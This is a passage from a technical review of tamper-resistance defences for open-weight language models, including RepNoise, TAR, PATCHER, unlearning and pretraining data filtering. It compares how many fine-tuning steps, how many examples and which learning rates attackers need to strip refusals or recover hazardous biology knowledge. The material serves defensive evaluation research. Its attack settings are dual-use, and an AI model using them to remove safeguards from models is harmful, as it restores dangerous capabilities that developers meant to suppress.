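Secret strings and adaptive weighting can't protect open-weight models, so developers have to add any defence before release. Most of these defences are an extra round of training that changes the weights so that later harmful fine-tuning makes little progress or ruins the model. After release, the attacker has the finished model and chooses the data, learning rate and duration of the fine-tuning.

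The first evidence that a defence works usually comes from its designers, who attack their own model and an undefended one. Their results are easier to interpret if we know what kind of attacker they designed the defence to resist. Before running the long attacks already mentioned, Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences to find this out. Twelve date from 2025 or later. The survey doesn't cover other approaches, such as filtering the pretraining data or reshaping the weights to slow down later training.

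### Blocking harmful learning or making it destructive

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can aim to prevent either. Twelve of the fifteen defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, a strategy that Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring. Vaccine, for example, trains the model to keep refusing while its internal activity is disturbed. LoX needs no training of its own. It extends the weight change produced by safety training further along that change's main directions.

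The other three defences, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, use self-destruction. An attacker can still make progress by training the model on harmful data, but the defences are designed to make that progress destroy the model's general ability. SDD, for example, trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated harmless text. An attacker has to undo this habit, and the designers intend that to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

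This report classes MLAC, the method Henderson and colleagues proposed in *Self-Destructing Models*, as anchoring despite the paper's title, because it is designed to keep the harmful task hard to learn while preserving the model's other abilities.

The defence's strategy determines what a test has to measure. A harmfulness score can show that an anchoring defence has held. For a self-destruction defence, the evaluator must also measure general ability during the attack, because a rising harmfulness score doesn't mean that the attack has succeeded.

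### Four ways to represent the attacker

Three losses matter here, each of which depends on the model's weights, θ: L_s(θ) is low when the model refuses harmful requests, L_c(θ) is low when it does ordinary tasks well, and L_h(θ) is low when it reproduces harmful answers. A developer wants the first two low, so every defence in the survey starts from

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ).

Each defence then adds something that represents a future attack. Zloczower and colleagues find four templates for doing this.

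**Bounded perturbation.** The defender looks for the small disturbance, δ, that does the most damage to the model's behaviour, and trains the model to behave well in spite of it:

loss = max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ).

Δ is the set of allowed disturbances, which may act on the weights or on the model's internal activity, and λ sets how much the extra term counts. Vaccine, Targeted Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning follow this template, and LoX approximates it without training. The template assumes a limit on how far the attacker moves the model. The loss does not prepare the model for training that moves the weights outside Δ.

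**Information removal.** The defender tries to erase whatever the model could use to produce harmful answers:

loss = L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R(θ; D_h).

D_h is the defender's own collection of harmful examples, and R measures how much usable structure remains in the model's internal activity when it processes them. The minus sign means that training pushes the harmful loss up. RepNoise and part of a defence called KT-IPA follow this template. It assumes that the attacker must rely on the internal features that the defender found and erased. It does not account for an attacker who trains long enough to build new features, or whose data depend on features that D_h did not reveal.

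**Look-ahead.** The defender simulates an attack and penalises bad results in the attacked model, θ′:

loss = L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h).

The simulated attack can take one step, as in *Booster*, or many, as in TAR. The penalty term R can penalise harmful progress, as in anchoring defences, or reward a collapse of general ability, as in CTRAP. These defences assume that a real attack will stay within the length and recipe of the simulated one.

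**Coupling.** The defender ties harmful learning to the loss of general ability without simulating an attack:

loss = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c),

where D_c is a set of ordinary tasks. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary data point in opposite directions, which means that a step towards harmful answers is a step away from competence. SDD creates a similar link through its choice of training answers. Both assume that the link still holds after the attacker has moved the weights.

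The boundaries between the templates aren't always clear. KT-IPA combines two of them, and Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under bounded perturbation in their table but discuss it as a look-ahead defence in their text. The scheme is mainly useful for showing that each defence has some finite attack built into it. Protection doesn't necessarily stop exactly where that attack does, because training often generalises beyond its examples, so experiments are needed to find the budget at which a defence fails.

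### RepNoise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, began from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves harmful abilities in place and merely routes around them. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove the information that an attacker would recover. It trains the model on three terms at once:

loss = loss on harmless text + α × noise loss − β × loss on harmful answers.

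The harmless term preserves general ability. Subtracting the harmful loss makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. The noise term measures how much the model's internal activity on harmful text differs, at each layer, from random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and training reduces this difference. If the match were perfect, the activity would contain no information about the text for an attacker's training to use.

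The defence includes a noise term because subtracting the harmful loss mostly changes the last few layers and leaves useful information in the earlier ones. Rosati and colleagues checked this by building weaker versions of the defence, some of which kept certain layers fixed. The table shows harmfulness scores from 0 to 1 for Llama-2-7b-chat after attacks with two data budgets at the same learning rate.

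| Version of the defence | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| No noise term | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Layers 10–20 kept fixed | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Last layer kept fixed | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Full RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 |

With 1,000 harmful examples, the full defence and the version with a fixed last layer are indistinguishable. With 10,000, the full defence still works, but the fixed-layer version fails almost completely. If the designers had tested only the smaller budget, they would have had no reason to prefer the full defence.

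Their main test ran six attacks, using both data budgets at three learning rates, with examples from BeaverTails, a large public collection of harmful questions and answers. After the attacks, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74 and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13. Both had scored 0.05 before any attack. The larger budget, 10,000 examples, is 200 times the 50 that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had used to undo most of the same model's refusals. RepNoise had little effect on general ability. The model's MMLU score went from 46% to 45%, and the defended model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did.

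The scores are averages from a classifier trained on BeaverTails. They are not refusal rates, and an incoherent answer could also score low.

The attacks covered a narrow range, with the highest learning rate only 2.7 times the lowest, but even this difference could change which defence looked best. Security Vectors, a rival defence that requires control over the attacker's training, scored 0.07 and 0.08 at the lowest rate, slightly better than RepNoise, but 0.52 and 0.66 at the highest. Rosati and colleagues report that higher learning rates, more data or a thorough search for good settings can still defeat RepNoise, and say it isn't yet a comprehensive defence.

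The attacker's examples also came from the same collection as the defender's. When the designers left five categories of harm out of the defence training and attacked with those categories, the scores stayed at 0.14 or below. But an attack with a different set of harmful questions could break the defence, and a defence trained on questions and answers gave no protection against training on toxic text. Harmless fine-tuning on one of the five writing tasks also weakened the defence, raising the score of the 1,000-example attack from 0.08 to 0.27. A budget of 10,000 examples therefore describes RepNoise's resistance only to data similar to the defender's own.

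### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) took the look-ahead approach in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, TAR, has one version for removing knowledge and another for refusals. They applied the knowledge-removal version to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

1. The defender applies an ordinary unlearning method, which pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards fixed random values.
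2. The defender copies the model and attacks the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning. For biology, the simulated attacks come in six types, which combine three arrangements of data with two learning rates.
3. At points along the simulated attack, the defender measures how evenly the copy spreads its predictions over all possible next tokens in hazardous text. An even spread means that the copy has no idea what comes next, which is what the defender wants.
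4. The defender works out which change in the attacked copy's weights would make the spread more even, and applies it to the original model. This is a shortcut, since the exact calculation would have to trace the effect of the original weights through all 64 steps.
5. Another term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was. The defender repeats steps 2 to 5 for 750 rounds.

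The designers then ran up to 26 attacks for each subject, usually with 500 steps at batch size 64, and repeated each with three random seeds. On WMDP-Bio, the undefended model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% on average after them. A model given only the unlearning of step 1 averaged 61.6% after the attacks, so most of the resistance came from training against simulated attacks.

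This resistance came with a drop in accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to biology, from 67.3% to 54.7%. Reducing the weight of the tamper-resistance term to a quarter raised accuracy to 62.5%, but the average WMDP-Bio score after the attacks also rose, to 39.9%. When TAR kept the hazardous knowledge suppressed during an attack, the attacked model's general ability was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because preserving ability is the attacker's problem. However, honest users must also keep hazardous material out of their own training data or risk ruining the model.

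The 35.2% figure is an average over the designers' attacks, but a break point depends on the most effective attack. Two of the 26 biology attacks used only harmless biology text, and they count towards the average like the others. Tamirisa and colleagues also say that TAR does not resist attacks with LoRA, which any attacker could choose. Again, no test used a higher learning rate than the highest in the simulated attacks.

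Another experiment shows how much the result depended on which attacks the designers simulated in training. One kind of attack, which had broken earlier versions of TAR, brought WMDP-Bio scores to 58.7% on average against a version trained without it. After the designers added a 64-step version of that attack to the simulations, the figure fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They present this as evidence that they can patch weaknesses as they find them. It is also evidence that an attack left out of training can be much more effective than the average suggests.

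TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five attacks, each with ten passes through 541 harmful conversations, and then gave the model a standard set of harmful requests. The attacked TAR model fulfilled 63.9% of them, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary safety training. Before the attacks, the TAR model fulfilled more of the requests than the ordinary model (31.4% against 14.7%) and scored lower on a test of conversation (6.3 out of 10 against 8.1).

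### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The original version of the TAR paper stated that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning. It described up to 28 attacks, most with 1,000 steps and some with 5,000. The abstract of the latest version says "hundreds of steps", and the standard test is now 500 steps. An appendix explains what happened between the two versions.

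The collection of ordinary conversations meant to preserve the model's general ability contained a lot of the hazardous material that TAR was supposed to suppress. This left the model open to attacks that used only prompts. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the collection and trained new models, which did not have this weakness.

The number of steps changed because of a different problem. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the finding and traced it to a software fault. They had set different random seeds to shuffle the data differently in each run, but the training library used its own default seed instead. The test attacks therefore presented the data only in orders that had already occurred in the simulated attacks, which made the search budget smaller than the designers believed.

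After correcting the fault, the designers repeated one 1,000-step attack with five different orderings. In all five runs, the attacker made no lasting progress for about 500 steps. After that, the runs diverged. They therefore cut the standard test to 500 steps and reported averages over three seeds.

The corrected claim is better supported than the original, and the designers are open about the reasons. But they chose the new budget after seeing where the defence stopped working reliably. The 500 steps reflect how long TAR held up against their attacks, not how many steps a real attacker could run. The paper's threat model still gives 1,000 to 5,000 steps as a reasonable budget for an attacker.

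### PATCHER

TAR has to run new simulated attacks for every update to the defended model, so longer simulations quickly require too much compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes PATCHER, which needs less compute because it uses each simulated attack many times. PATCHER isn't among the fifteen methods in the survey, but it fits the look-ahead template.

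PATCHER alternates between two stages. In the attack stage, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ, which the paper calls an attack vector. In the defence stage, the defender trains the original model on safe answers for 1,000 steps while holding δ fixed, using the loss

loss = ½ L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ L_safe(θ).

L_safe is low when the model answers harmful requests safely, so the model learns to do this both as it is and with the attack vector added to its weights. After 1,000 steps the vector is out of date, and the defender computes a new one. Fifteen rounds take 15,000 defence steps and 4,500 simulated attack steps. Running a new 300-step attack for every defence step would take 4.5 million attack steps. In the designers' measurements, PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as plain safety training.

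The paper gives a mathematical reason for longer simulations. The defender would like to follow the gradient that most improves the model's safety after the real attack, which lasts T_test steps, but only has an estimate from a simulated attack of T_train steps. If the simulated attack is no longer than the real one, and under some assumptions about smoothness, the relative error of the estimate is at most

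η × [M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms.

Here η is the learning rate, M₋ and M₊ describe how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change as the weights move, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The second part of the bracket shrinks as the simulated attack gets longer, and disappears when it is as long as the real one. The first part comes from the same shortcut that TAR uses, and it keeps growing with the length of the real attack even when the simulation is equally long. The result assumes that the real attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulated one.

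The experimental results partly match the theory. PATCHER gave little protection when its simulated attacks ran for 50 steps. Resistance improved quickly as the simulations grew to 300 steps, and further increases helped less. The designers suggest that long simulated attacks drift away from the real attack because the two use different data.

In the standard test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. A judge model then rated its answers to three sets of harmful requests. Compared with plain safety training, PATCHER reduced the share of fully harmful answers from 56% to 18% on the first set, from 39% to 18% on the second and from 59% to 27% on the third. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it reduced the share on the first set from 91% to 56%, still above the smaller model's 18%.

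The size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. Averaged over the three sets, PATCHER cut harmful answers by 59% according to the main judge but by only 22% to 27% according to four others. It came out ahead under every judge, so the ranking looks more reliable than the margin. The margin also shrank when the attacker's examples came from a different source. With one such dataset, 71% of answers to the first set of requests were fully harmful, compared with 76% for plain safety training.

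PATCHER's designers tested it against a wider range of attacks than RepNoise's designers used in their main test. Changing only the optimiser raised the overall share of harmful answers from 4.0% to 44.9%. LoRA attacks with a higher learning rate than the simulated attacks raised it above 60%, although PATCHER still did better against them than the other defences.

PATCHER's designers also varied the data budget and the training budget separately, which few designers do. PATCHER kept a steady lead over plain safety training when the attacker trained for longer on the same examples, but its protection gradually weakened as the number of examples grew. They tentatively suggest that a larger dataset produces more varied updates, some of which move the model in directions that the attack vectors did not cover. If this is right, a test that only extends the training time could miss the attacker's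 easier option of collecting more examples.

### Comparing results across designers

The budgets behind the three defences have little in common.

| Defence | Simulated attack | Test attack | Distinct harmful examples in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | none | 1,000 or 10,000 examples | 1,000 or 10,000 |
| TAR (biology) | 64 steps, 4,096 example passes | 500 steps, usually 32,000 example passes | at most 7,558 in most attacks |
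| PATCHER | 300 steps, 1,200 example passes | 2,000 steps, 8,000 example passes | 200 |

PATCHER's simulated attack runs for almost five times as many steps as TAR's, but it processes less than a third as many examples, counting repeats, because it uses batches of 4 and TAR uses batches of 64. The learning rates also differ. Both methods use an update rule that moves each weight by very roughly the learning rate at each step, so multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives a crude upper limit on how far a weight can move. This limit is 0.0030 for PATCHER and 0.0026 for TAR at its higher rate. PATCHER's claim to train against stronger attacks is therefore true if strength is measured in steps, but it isn't clear that it holds on any other measure.

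The tests are no easier to put in order, so these figures can't be used to rank the three defences. PATCHER's test runs four times as many steps as TAR's but processes a quarter as many examples, counting repeats. Only a fifth of its data is harmful, and having so few harmful examples favours PATCHER, which weakens as the data budget grows. TAR's biology test measures the recovery of technical knowledge, while the other two measure harmful answers.

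Each paper includes a comparison in which the designers attack several defences under one protocol. These comparisons can show that a method outperforms others on a given model with given data, and the ablations in the RepNoise and TAR papers give good evidence that particular parts of each method contribute. But the designers also build the models for the competing defences, and those models tend to do badly. In the RepNoise tests, Vaccine was no better than no defence in most attacks. In the TAR tests, a RepNoise model fulfilled 74.5% of harmful requests after the attacks, slightly more than a model with ordinary safety training, though the two started from different base models. In the PATCHER tests, TAR did much worse than ordinary safety training, at 91% against 56% on the first set of requests.

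Each new method appears to succeed where the previous one failed. The older methods may be weak outside their original tests, and independent re-tests of RepNoise and TAR support this. Designers may also put less effort into tuning a rival's method than their own. PATCHER's designers searched for good settings for Vaccine and Booster but kept most of TAR's original settings, even though they ran it on a much smaller model with a far smaller batch size.

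No such test can establish the minimum an attacker needs to break a defence, because a different attack may succeed with the same budget or less. For example, the 66-step attack on TAR by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues used a learning rate within the range of TAR's own simulated attacks.

### Training and testing at one attack length

A look-ahead defence trains the model against a simulated attack of a particular length, K steps, so testing it at a single attack length can give distorted results. The training loss depends on the model's state during those K steps or at their end, but not on what happens if the attack continues. A change that only delays the attacker's progress until step K + 1 would therefore lower the loss as much as one that prevents it.

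Tamirisa and colleagues saw something similar within the simulated attack. In an early design, they trained the model to maximise the attacker's loss. The loss became extremely high for the first few simulated steps but stayed low at later ones. When they trained for the even spread of predictions instead, the defence held through all 64 steps.

TAR's resistance lasted well beyond 64 steps, so it was not limited to the length of the simulated attacks used in training. The designers trained versions with simulated attacks of K = 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and attacked each for 1,000 steps. In every case the attacker's loss stayed high for a while and then dropped, but it stayed higher for longer when K was larger.

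Suppose one version of a defence holds for 100 steps and another for 400. They would look equally good in a test of 50 steps and equally useless in a test of 1,000, but in a test of 200 steps the first would fail completely and the second would succeed completely. Designers who run only one test can therefore get any of these results through their choice of length. This can happen unintentionally, because designers usually adjust a method until it does well on their standard attack. The method then tends to work best against attacks with similar length, data and learning rate, even if its loss contains no simulated attack.

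## Experiments on models whose dangerous knowledge was removed

Ten examples can undo a model's refusals because the model already contains the knowledge needed to do what the attacker asks. If the developer has removed that knowledge, the attacker has to train the model on the missing facts as well as train it to comply, and the amount of data needed should grow with the number of facts. Knowledge removal could therefore raise the data budget much further than a refusal safeguard can.

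This holds only if unlearning erases the facts from the weights. It may instead leave them there and only stop the model from using them, in which case a short round of further training may let the model use them all again.

### Telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

The number of steps an attack takes doesn't show whether the knowledge was hidden or missing. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that nobody knows how many steps relearning would take if the knowledge were gone, so there is no baseline for the count. Some defences also slow down fine-tuning in general, and a model with one may relearn slowly even if it has kept every fact.

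Deeb and Roger instead define removal in terms of information. One of their examples is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Suppose the true answer had been 1949 and the model had learned that. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from the ones we actually get. With Y as the answer, θ as the weights before unlearning and U as the unlearning procedure, the condition is

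I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Researchers can't calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, apply unlearning to all of them, and split them into a training set, T, and a test set, V. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and tests it on V. Since T contains no information about V, any improvement on V must come from knowledge still in the weights.

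They ran this test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three unlearning methods. Each attack trained on 628 facts for up to six epochs and tested the model on 157 others. They tried six learning rates and kept the best result. Their measure of success was

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after the attack ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same training.

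For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other abilities mostly intact, so these methods had hidden most of the knowledge rather than removed it. The facts included dates of historical events and questions from WMDP, the larger test that includes WMDP-Bio. Even when Deeb and Roger applied one method so strongly that it ruined the model's performance on unrelated text, the attack still recovered most of the facts.

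The result was different for facts the model had learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, taught them to the model and then applied unlearning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Knowledge added by fine-tuning may be more superficial and easier to erase, so researchers who test unlearning on facts they have just taught the model may overestimate how well it works.

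The test can reveal hidden knowledge, but finding none doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also works only for separate facts, not for skills such as programming.

When knowledge is only hidden, an attacker can recover the facts they want by training the model on related ones. Even unrelated data can be enough. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used it to restore almost all of a model's earlier performance. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), however, found that attacks were strong when the attacker had the forgotten examples themselves, and that attacks with indirect substitutes recovered far less. Its experiments used TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors that researchers teach to a model by fine-tuning. The disagreement therefore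 fits the pattern that Deeb and Roger found, although the experiments differ in other ways too.

### Unlearning undone in a few steps

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how little training it takes to bring unlearned knowledge back. They used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then attacked the resulting models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or disturbing their internal activity. The table gives the WMDP-Bio score for the best version of each method before and after the most effective of these attacks. The last column gives scores out of 10 on a conversation test taken before the attacks.

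| Method | Before | After the most effective attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 65% | 7.1 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 64% | 7.1 |
| PB&J | 31% | 64% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

Every method that left the model able to hold a conversation lost at least 30 points of protection. TAR was the only method that resisted, but its models were so incoherent that Che and colleagues considered the resistance unremarkable. They trained most of their TAR models against simulated attacks of 16 steps, while TAR's designers used 64.

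Their shortest attack was a single training step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers, so it used no harmful examples. It raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on so little harmless text can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous biology, so the unlearning methods must have left those answers in the weights.

The paper's main text gives an upper limit of 16 steps and 128 examples for all the fine-tuning attacks, but its appendix lists some with 400 examples and up to 50 steps. Some of the highest scores in the table may come from these longer attacks, though the one-step result doesn't depend on them.

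### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by keeping it out of the model. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, one on unfiltered text and the others on text without documents about hazardous biology. Their strong filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a technical word list. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Their weak filter was the same, except that in the final stage it used a classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. All the models trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and had little effect on general ability. The weakly filtered model scored 44.7% on MMLU, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered one.

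Measuring what the filter removed was harder, because a model can do well on WMDP-Bio with little knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models the answer options without the questions, and all three chose correctly for 405 of the 1,273 questions. They called these shortcut questions and put the remaining 868 into a "robust" test. They also made a cloze test, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options together.

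| Model before any attack | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

On the cloze test, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered models were close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The main attack used 24,453 biology documents supplied by the creators of WMDP. They include the kind of papers that O'Brien and colleagues describe as the source of the test questions, so the material was highly relevant. Each model trained on the whole collection for two epochs, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Training raised the filtered models' scores, but they stayed below the unfiltered baseline, which was the researchers' criterion for resistance. The published curves average four runs, two that trained all the weights and two that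 used LoRA, so the best run scored somewhat higher than the curves show.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal activity on hazardous text no longer resembles the original activity. Before any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions. But the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much harmful fine-tuning as the circuit-broken ones. Circuit breaking also lost its effect quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Unrelated text can uncover hidden knowledge but can't supply missing facts, so the filtered models' stable scores are good evidence that filtering kept much of the knowledge out of the weights.

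Filtering did much less to protect refusals. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two smaller models from another research group, one of which had been pretrained without toxic and harmful text. After five epochs of training on 3,900 harmful examples, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the pretraining text, but not for general tendencies such as compliance, which require no particular facts.

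A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so an attacker who has the right document needs no training data to get a filtered model to work with it. Circuit breaking prevented models, even filtered ones, from using the abstract in this way, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who has the document could simply read it, which limits how much the model helps. That argument is weaker for models that can combine and reason about many documents, and the experiment tested only questions that a single abstract could answer.

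They also doubt that 10,000 steps is a large obstacle in itself. Someone who can run 100 steps has the hardware, software and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data is more likely to be the bottleneck. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, so they infer that suitable training material might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. That inference is rough, because the total also includes the cost of writing the test questions.

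### The sizes of earlier attacks

To compare their attack with earlier ones, O'Brien and colleagues listed the largest settings in ten papers that fine-tuned models with at least a billion parameters to recover hazardous biology knowledge. Besides papers already discussed, the list includes work led by Hu, Fan, Sheshadri, Muhamed, Qian and Łucki.

| Paper | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps |
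|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
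| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 |

The largest number of distinct examples is 40,000 times the smallest, and the largest number of steps is 1,250 times the smallest. The examples also aren't equivalent, because Deeb and Roger trained on multiple-choice questions, while O'Brien and colleagues trained on passages of up to 2,048 tokens.

A defence that survives 20 steps on two examples may fail after 50 steps on a hundred, so two papers that both report resistance may be making very different claims. The table gives the length of the longest run, which can be much greater than the length an attack needs to succeed.

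### Steps needed to reach a fixed score

Rosati and colleagues made such comparisons easier by attacking many models in the same way and stopping each run once the model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio. They trained on 1,020 of the WMDP-Bio questions and tested on the other 255. Each attack updated all the model's weights, using batches of six questions for up to 510 steps, or three epochs. They repeated each attack with three seeds at each of five learning rates. The models included nine Llama models with published defences and the strongly filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues.

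The last column of the table compares each defended model with the undefended one, using the learning rate that broke each model fastest.

| Model | Score before | 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-6 | 8 × 10^-6 | 10^-5 | 3 × 10^-5 | Ratio at best rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 300* | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 | 2.3 |
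| RMU | 26% | >510 | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 2.3 |
| RepNoise | 33% | >510 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 | 3.0 |
| SimNPO | 34% | >510 | 63 | 43 | 40 | 30 | 3.0 |
| NPO | 28% | >510 | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 | 4.0 |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | >510 | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 | 4.3 |
| GradDiff | 23% | >510 | 223* | 90 | 70 | 50 | 5.0 |
| TAR | 29% | >510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 | 6.6 |
| Strong filter | 41% | – | – | – | >510 | 126 | no matching reference |

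\* The average appears to include one run that never reached 60%.

The eleventh defence was SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues' own method, which makes training unstable. Models protected by it collapsed within ten steps at every learning rate, which the researchers count as a success for the defender.

At the lowest learning rate, the undefended Llama model broke after 93 steps, while seven of the nine defended models withstood all 510, so they lasted at least 5.5 times as long. At the next rate, the undefended model broke after 30 steps and RepNoise after 40, or 1.3 times as many, while TAR lasted 4.2 times as long as the undefended model.

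The learning rate also changes the step count more than any of the Llama defences does. Raising it cut the undefended model's count from 93 to 10, a factor of 9.3, while the largest increase from any defence, measured at the best learning rates, was a factor of 6.6. Step counts from two papers that attack the same defence at different learning rates can therefore differ by more than the effect of the defence itself.

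The random seed matters too. At the second-lowest rate, GradDiff's three runs averaged 223 steps, with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures fit two attacks that succeeded after about 80 steps and one that was still below 60% at step 510. In that case, an attacker who could try three runs would have needed about 80 steps rather than 223.

These ratios are uncertain because the starting scores differed and because Rosati and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over roughly the first 50 steps. The undefended model crossed the threshold at step 10, when the rate was about a fifth of its peak, so a different warmup could change the ratios considerably.

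At the highest learning rate, every run ended within the first epoch, so the attacker used each question at most once. The undefended model needed about 60 distinct questions, TAR about 400 and the filtered model about 760. All three are small amounts of data.

The 60% threshold also means different things in different papers. Rosati and colleagues' undefended Llama model began at 48%, but Che and colleagues and Tamirisa and colleagues both measured about 70% for a closely related model, which would put an undefended model above the threshold before any attack. The way an evaluator presents the questions evidently affects the score a great deal, so the number of steps to reach "60% on WMDP-Bio" in one paper can't be applied to another.

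### 10,000 steps or 126

O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered model resisted 10,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning, while Rosati and colleagues brought it to 60% in an average of 126 steps. These results seem contradictory, but the two attacks differ in several ways.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 24,453 biology documents | 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions with answers |
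| Test | robust multiple-choice and cloze questions | 255 other WMDP-Bio questions |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10^-5 | 3 × 10^-5 |
| Batch size | 16 | 6 |
| Score before the attack | 39.9% on all questions, 34.7% on robust questions | 40.8% |
| Attack succeeds if | the score reaches the unfiltered baseline | the score passes 60% |

The starting scores don't explain the contradiction, since the two papers agree to within a point on the full set of questions. The thresholds make it worse, because the unfiltered model scored 52.8% on all questions before any attack, so Rosati and colleagues' 60% target is harder to reach than the one O'Brien and colleagues set. If Rosati and colleagues had stopped at the unfiltered model's score, they would probably have needed fewer than 126 steps.

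The learning rate may explain part of the difference. At 10^-5, the filtered model had reached only 48% after 510 steps, while at 3 × 10^-5 it passed 60% in 126 steps. O'Brien and colleagues' longer attack used a rate between these. Rosati and colleagues also report that the unfiltered version of this model doesn't learn effectively at rates below 10^-5, so the longer attack ran at only about twice the lowest useful rate. But it used larger batches and almost 80 times as many steps as the 126-step run, and a rate one-third lower seems unlikely to cancel that out.

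The training data is a more likely explanation. Some WMDP questions rely on the same information, which is why Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions before using the test. A model trained on 1,020 of the questions can therefore learn facts that answer some of the other 255, in the form the test requires. The biology documents probably contain many of the same facts, but spread through hundreds of millions of tokens of scientific prose.

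Training on the questions can also teach the model to exploit the test. Shortcut questions make up 32% of WMDP-Bio, and O'Brien and colleagues excluded them from their robust test, while Rosati and colleagues apparently did not. We can work out how much this could matter. If the filtered model learned to answer every shortcut question correctly and learned nothing else, its score on the full test would be

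0.318 × 100% + 0.682 × 34.7% ≈ 55.5%.

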